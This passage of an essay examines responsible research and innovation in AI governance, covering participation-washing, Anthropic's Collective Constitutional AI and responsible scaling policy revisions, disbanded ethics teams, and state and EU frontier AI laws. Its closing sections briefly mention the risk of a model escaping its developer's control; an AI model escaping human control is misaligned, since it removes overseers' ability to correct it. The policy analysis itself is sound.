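| No substitution for human rights | Yes: legal compliance was a separate criterion | Yes: existing law still applied | Disputed: rights restated as voluntary guidance |
| Clear relation to law, including conflicts | Partly: compliance required, conflicts not covered | No | Partly: law comes first, but conflicts get little attention |

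SPICE is the thickest by Wagner's six criteria, and the guidelines do better than Horizon 2020 on paper. But the criteria leave out the funders' control of the money, which gave the SPICE panel its power. Wagner asks for oversight but doesn't ask whether the overseer can stop anything, so a company could meet all six criteria and still release a product that its own independent board opposed.

### Does RRI avoid politics?

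That gap between advice and authority is central to a different criticism, this time of RRI itself. Michiel van Oudheusden, a social scientist then at the University of Liège, thought that its advocates said a lot about dialogue and very little about power. In *Where are the politics in responsible innovation?* (2014), he examined NanoSoc, a Flemish nanotechnology project that started in 2006. NanoSoc predates RRI as a policy, but it drew on the same ideas and some of the same people.

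Social scientists ran NanoSoc from the beginning, an advantage that most later projects lacked. They brought nanoscientists from two research institutes together with citizens and interest groups, and asked them which developments were likely and which were desirable. The organisers assumed that everyone would cooperate and that more viewpoints would produce better decisions, but various participants treated the public as ignorant and in need of science lessons. Scientists and industry representatives saw the project mainly as a way to influence policy, while the organisers often cared more about the exchange of views. When this caused friction, the organisers appealed for more cooperation. Nobody did a formal follow-up study, but van Oudheusden concludes that NanoSoc had no tangible effect on strategic decisions at either institute.

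He thinks RRI has the same weaknesses. Its advocates rarely study how some participants get their way in a discussion. They also treat deliberation as neutral, although it disadvantages people who rank economic concerns first or think elected bodies should decide. And participants have no mandate, so nobody has to act on their conclusions.

Some institutions even like RRI for being unpolitical. The 2024 article *On with critique!* cites a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose researchers thought RRI could help govern military AI partly because it might bypass political obstacles. They meant mainly rivalry between states, which it is reasonable to want to bypass. But their "relevant stakeholders" were chiefly academics and industry, and a process limited to those two groups would exclude the people against whom the military uses AI.

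RRI's founders can answer some of this. Stilgoe and colleagues left the aims open because values differ between places, and fixing the aims in advance would settle the political question before anyone had met to discuss it. Owen and colleagues wanted society to choose the problems that innovation should address, which is a political aim. Van Oudheusden himself suggests ways to improve RRI: recording discussions and showing participants who dominates them, agreeing on the rules with everyone beforehand, and tying the results to formal policy-making. The first two are easy, but the last requires a government or funder to accept a limit on its own discretion, and the Horizon 2020 experience suggests that few will do so voluntarily.

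### Can a competitive business be responsible in this sense?

In *The Emerging Concept of Responsible Innovation* (2015), the philosophers Vincent Blok and Pieter Lemmens doubt that RRI could work in a company even if all participants were equal. They point out that most innovation happens in business, while most research on responsible innovation has concerned universities. Their reasons for doubt concern competition and uncertainty.

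RRI calls for innovators to be transparent, but a company makes money by knowing something that others don't, and it loses that advantage if it shares its plans with everyone affected. It may even gain by widening the gap in knowledge, for instance by making claims about a product's abilities that it cannot yet justify. RRI also calls for everyone to share responsibility, yet the investor alone bears the financial risk and will insist on making the decision. A campaign group that takes part loses the independence that allowed it to put pressure on the company, and it shares the blame if the product turns out badly.

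The charge has some empirical support. *Responsible Innovation (RI) in the midst of an innovation crisis*, a 2020 editorial by Lucien von Schomberg and Blok, describes exercises that Frost, Braun and Kropp ran with people in the middle of innovation projects. Participants treated marketability as "the precondition for all others", so social and environmental aims counted only if the product could sell.

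Another difficulty, which Blok and Lemmens raise, is deciding what a developer is responsible for if nobody can foresee a technology's effects. Many groups took part in developing biofuels, which looked clean and renewable, but then farmers switched to growing fuel crops and food prices rose, with the worst effects in poor countries. In 2008 the European Commission recommended a code under which nanotechnology researchers would remain accountable for the effects of their work on present and future generations. Taken literally, the code would make researchers liable for effects they could not have known about, but if being accountable has no consequences for them, the commitment is empty.

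The defenders have a fairly good reply on uncertainty. René von Schomberg agrees that technology is unpredictable and concludes that a society should avoid committing too heavily to one technology and should keep adjusting its research plans. By the same reasoning, a biofuel developer who could not have foreseen the rise in food prices is still responsible for watching for such effects and responding to them. On that view, the biofuels case supports RRI, provided somebody could have stopped the subsidies and mandates once prices rose.

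Blok and Lemmens's position on competition is weaker, because they are too quick to treat transparency as all or nothing. A drug company shows its trial data to a regulator but keeps its manufacturing process from its rivals, and AI developers could make similar disclosures to auditors. But drug companies disclose their data because the law requires all of them to. Without such a rule, a more candid company is at a disadvantage, and RRI can't prevent this by itself. Blok and Lemmens conclude that innovation itself has to change, and they suggest open-source and commons-based projects as examples. This would reduce secrecy in AI, but developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so they would lose some of their ability to respond to problems.

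### When inclusion becomes participation-washing

Companies can also adopt public involvement, the most visible part of RRI, while keeping all the decisions to themselves. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of this in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Machine learning already depends on the work of many people who label images or solve the puzzles websites use to detect bots, mostly for little or no pay or credit. Consultation is typically short, and the designers take what they find useful. Participation as justice means lasting relationships in which affected people share power over the design. In their account, participation-washing is presenting work or brief consultation as if it were participation as justice. They want developers to recognise and pay for participation as work, adapt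 participation to each setting, sustain it over time, and record where it failed.

Anthropic's 2023 experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, is a good test of the charge because the company published its method and results. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written set of principles for how the model should behave. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, it asked about 1,000 American adults to help write an alternative. The participants used Polis, a website where people propose short statements and vote on each other's, to contribute 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support, and reworded them as principles.

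About half of the ideas in the public version overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The two models performed about equally on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test.

Stilgoe and colleagues borrow three criteria for judging such exercises from the French sociologist Michel Callon and his co-authors: intensity, openness and quality. Intensity is how early the organisers consult people and how carefully they choose the group. Here the organisers chose the sample carefully but consulted it late. Anthropic had already decided to build a general-purpose chatbot, sell it and govern it with a list of principles, and it asked only about the list.

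Openness is about how diverse the group is and whom it represents. The organisers chose participants to reflect the American population by age, gender, income and region, which is better than inviting enthusiasts. But people in many other countries also use Claude, and they could not vote.

Quality, meaning the seriousness and continuity of the discussion, was the weakest point. There was only one round, and people on Polis can vote on statements but can't reply to them, so nobody had to answer an objection or had much reason to change their mind. NASA's asteroid sessions required far more of both the participants and the agency.

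Anthropic did not release the public's model as a product. When it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

Adopting one principle gave the public some influence, and a company interested only in appearances probably would not have trained and tested a second model. The exercise was real research, and it showed that public input can shape a model. As participation it was limited, because the public had influence only where Anthropic chose to accept it. It would become participation-washing if Anthropic cited it as evidence that the public had approved of Claude. Anthropic could easily have given the participants some power by promising beforehand to adopt their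 principles or publish its reasons for rejecting each one.

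## Do voluntary commitments hold inside AI companies, or is binding law needed?

Most company programmes with "responsible" in the name draw little on RRI. IBM's AI Fairness 360, for example, is a software toolkit for detecting bias in datasets, but using it doesn't involve asking members of the public whether they want the product. The record of these programmes still shows how well companies keep promises that outsiders cannot enforce, and RRI depends on such promises.

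### Do principles change what developers do?

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the simplest voluntary measure, a professional code. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, which updated it in 2018. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 awkward situations, such as deciding whether to copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home.

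The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, for students or professionals. This is discouraging for anyone who expects published principles alone to change behaviour, but the comparison group was also reminded about ethics, so the experiment only tested a detailed code against a general appeal. With 29 to 56 people in each group, it could also have missed a modest effect. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical choices among people who had a code.

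One follow-up result was more encouraging. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, and none of them would write test-evading software. Students who didn't mention it were more willing. The 19 may have been more attentive, but a story about a company that paid billions is probably easier to remember than a principle.

Recent research looks more at workplaces than at codes of ethics. Ruster's 2025 literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, identifies four common barriers: a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the habit of building software in separate modules, and organisational culture. Working in modules allows each team to regard the consequences as another team's business. Most of the available technical tools don't address these barriers. For example, a bias checker doesn't give an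 engineer who finds bias the authority to delay the launch. Ruster also cites a 2024 study of large global firms by Jacques Bughin, who found that they tended to over-engineer their principles and that extensive implementation was rare.

Commercial pressure can't be the only reason voluntary commitments fail to hold. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including police officers, researchers and charity workers. Nearly everyone in this field wants to reduce exploitation, but they disagree about what that requires. For example, a developer has to choose which features of an online advertisement count as signs of trafficking, and some of the usual ones also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. This seemingly technical choice determines whom the police will investigate.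 Do-Ngoc and Carmel found that people often held real ethical commitments, but that their institutions led them to act on some concerns and narrow or postpone others.

Fourteen interviews can't show how common this is. Neither Ruster nor Do-Ngoc and Carmel compared similar products built with and without a responsible AI process, and the evidence on RRI in Horizon 2020 has the same gap.

### Boards and teams

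Companies can also appoint people to raise concerns. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. It dissolved the council nine days later, after outsiders and its own staff objected to some of the members. Google said the council couldn't work as intended in the climate of the time. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) points out that the council would have had little power in any case, because its members were unpaid and were to meet only four times a year, and Google's engineers were free to ignore their advice.

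Biddle and colleagues propose that an ethics office has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central to what other departments do, so that removing it would cause serious disruption. Otherwise it is symbolic, however thoughtful its members are.

Some companies have cut teams meant to help put their voluntary commitments into practice. In 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, saying that it remained committed to the team's goals and that most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. In 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members of its ethics and society team, which had employed about 30 people in 2020 and had helped designers apply the company's AI principles. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, and said it was spending more on such work overall.

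OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it, saying it would spread the work across its research groups. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". When Brundage left that October, OpenAI broke up the team he had been advising on readiness for more powerful AI.

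The companies' explanations may be true. Specialists who sit with product teams can have more influence than a separate group, and critics objected to the same separation in the RRI work packages of European projects. But a specialist in a product team answers to a manager with a launch date, and outsiders can no longer easily tell whether anyone is doing the work. All three companies kept releasing products, which suggests that the teams had little power in Biddle and colleagues' sense. This test can mislead, though, because a company might also dissolve a team that had become powerful enough to be a nuisance.

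### How a responsible scaling policy works

AI laboratories have made more specific promises in their responsible scaling policies, which tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, grouping the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would have to move from the second level to the third, with filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

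Defenders therefore saw the policy as a conditional pause. The company would stop only if a danger appeared, and it made that commitment before it had a product to give up. Defenders also saw the policy as a draft for legislation, and they have been largely right. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the EU.

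Critics in AI safety dislike the name "responsible scaling policy" because it takes continued scaling for granted and lets developers call themselves responsible. They object even more to thresholds that a company sets for itself. The same company chooses which capabilities matter, runs the tests, interprets the results and bears the consequences if it concludes that a model has exceeded a threshold. By Wagner's criteria, such a policy does well on written standards and badly on independent oversight.

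The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. A company under more pressure could use the same ambiguity to justify delaying them.

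### Anthropic drops the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which no longer includes the pause commitment. The company argued that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also made the change because the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

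The old commitment was weaker than many people thought. From the start, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund never thought a pause was likely, but they criticise Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding.

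Version 3.0 keeps the third-level protections whatever competitors do. It moves tougher measures, such as security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "no hard commitments". Outside experts review the risk reports only in narrow circumstances, so the company still mostly evaluates itself, a practice Brundage has criticized across the industry. Williams and Freund opposed the change at first but came to accept it, because they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that nobody will keep. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments and skip the reports.

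Anthropic activated the third-level safeguards in May 2025. It says that the policy pushed it to develop better filters and that the burden was reasonable. Before reaching the higher levels, where compliance might have been impossible without help from governments and competitors, it dropped its commitment to pause. The policy therefore changed the company's behaviour, but only while compliance was manageable, and a pause commitment is meant for when it isn't. Anthropic also kept revising the new text, and lists three further versions by the end of May 2026.

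On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, a coalition led by the non-profit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the statement has more than 1,000 signatories and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

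The statement also says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair to version 3.0, which the company announced in a long post explaining its reasons. The signatories range from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who fears that superintelligence would kill everyone, to Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to go faster. At least one, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded a competitor, xAI. Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic's reputation for safety, but it is weak evidence about any particular safeguard.

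### A six-week delay

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which bears directly on the charge. Amodei rejects halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down. He defends Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers.

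Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage where he calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.

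The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran both measures through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because research continues in the meantime, although the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later.

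These numbers come from a single model with wide uncertainty, and they measure only delay. Amodei's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training, and six weeks of that work could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic fixed in that time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop.

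In February, Anthropic abandoned a rule that might have required a pause. In November, it chose to delay, though no rule required it to. The delay is evidence that its talk of safety is not empty. But the company decided how long the delay would last and what would count as ready, and it could have changed its mind at any time.

### The case for binding law

Much of the case for binding law now comes from AI companies themselves. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. In a new essay quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei warns that even if most developers are careful, "all it takes is the defection of one company". A law that applies to every company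 removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Such a law matters most for catastrophic risks, because a court can't put things right if thousands of people have died or the damage exceeds everything the company owns.

Williams and Freund had already argued that Anthropic's own reasoning obliged it to campaign harder for regulation. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) makes the same point in moral terms, arguing that anyone who builds such a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely has a duty to try to change those circumstances.

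In his essay, Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model can help to build its successors, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. Under his proposal, the government could block both a model's release and its use inside the company.

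Existing laws are milder. Three of them cover catastrophic risk from the most advanced models:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties for the largest developers | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, keep models secure | Publish a safety framework and follow it; send the state regular risk summaries | Register with the state and publish a safety framework |
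| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU's law is the strongest because the European Commission can also restrict a model or order its recall. This power is the nearest legal equivalent to the panel that delayed the SPICE balloon test, although it applies to models already on the market.

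The American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, through means such as weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. As Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, developers must report incidents to the state, but the reports are exempt from its public records law. The public may therefore never learn of the incidents. The fines are too small to deter developers, because the main duties apply to those with revenues above $500 million, and the maximum fine of $3 million is less than 0.6% of their annual sales.

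New York is still building its capacity to enforce the Act. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which will start in 2027 according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

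Under California's law, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty without requiring legislators to understand the technology in detail, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise less. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so its more ambitious voluntary goals presumably remain unenforceable.

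Federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have said AI will be a priority. One of the academics Stanton interviewed, Steven Cohen of Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto whatever they pass. Another, Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### Objections to relying on law

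Law is slow, as one would expect from the Collingridge dilemma. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree. New York's Act will take effect more than three years after Anthropic published its first policy. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A fixed threshold like this dates quickly because developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. Voluntary policies are much easier to update, but this also allowed Anthropic to drop its pause.

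Another worry is that regulation favours large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The state laws deal with this fairly well by reserving their heaviest duties for developers above the revenue threshold. Amodei's proposals are harder to judge. A limit on the pace of the whole industry would tend to preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began, which might be Anthropic, but the waiting period would most restrict the companies with the strongest models.

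Large firms can also shape the rules. The MisAnthropic signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and the new laws do require much the same kind of document that the company invented. That isn't necessarily sinister, since legislators needed a starting point and Anthropic had said openly that it hoped to influence them. The danger is that legislators also copied the document's weakness, which is that it lets developers decide which safeguards are good enough.

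A regulator with the power to block a model would face the same ambiguous tests that Anthropic did. Lifland expects contested judgments to be unavoidable, but he still wants the government to have this power because he thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own profits. But he doubts that domestic law is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would probably need an agreement.

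In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on controlling the models. They accept that AI is transformative and improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is safer whichever company's model the attackers used, and whether or not that company kept its promises. Resilience would do less against a model that escaped human control, which the pause commitment and the new laws were partly written to address.
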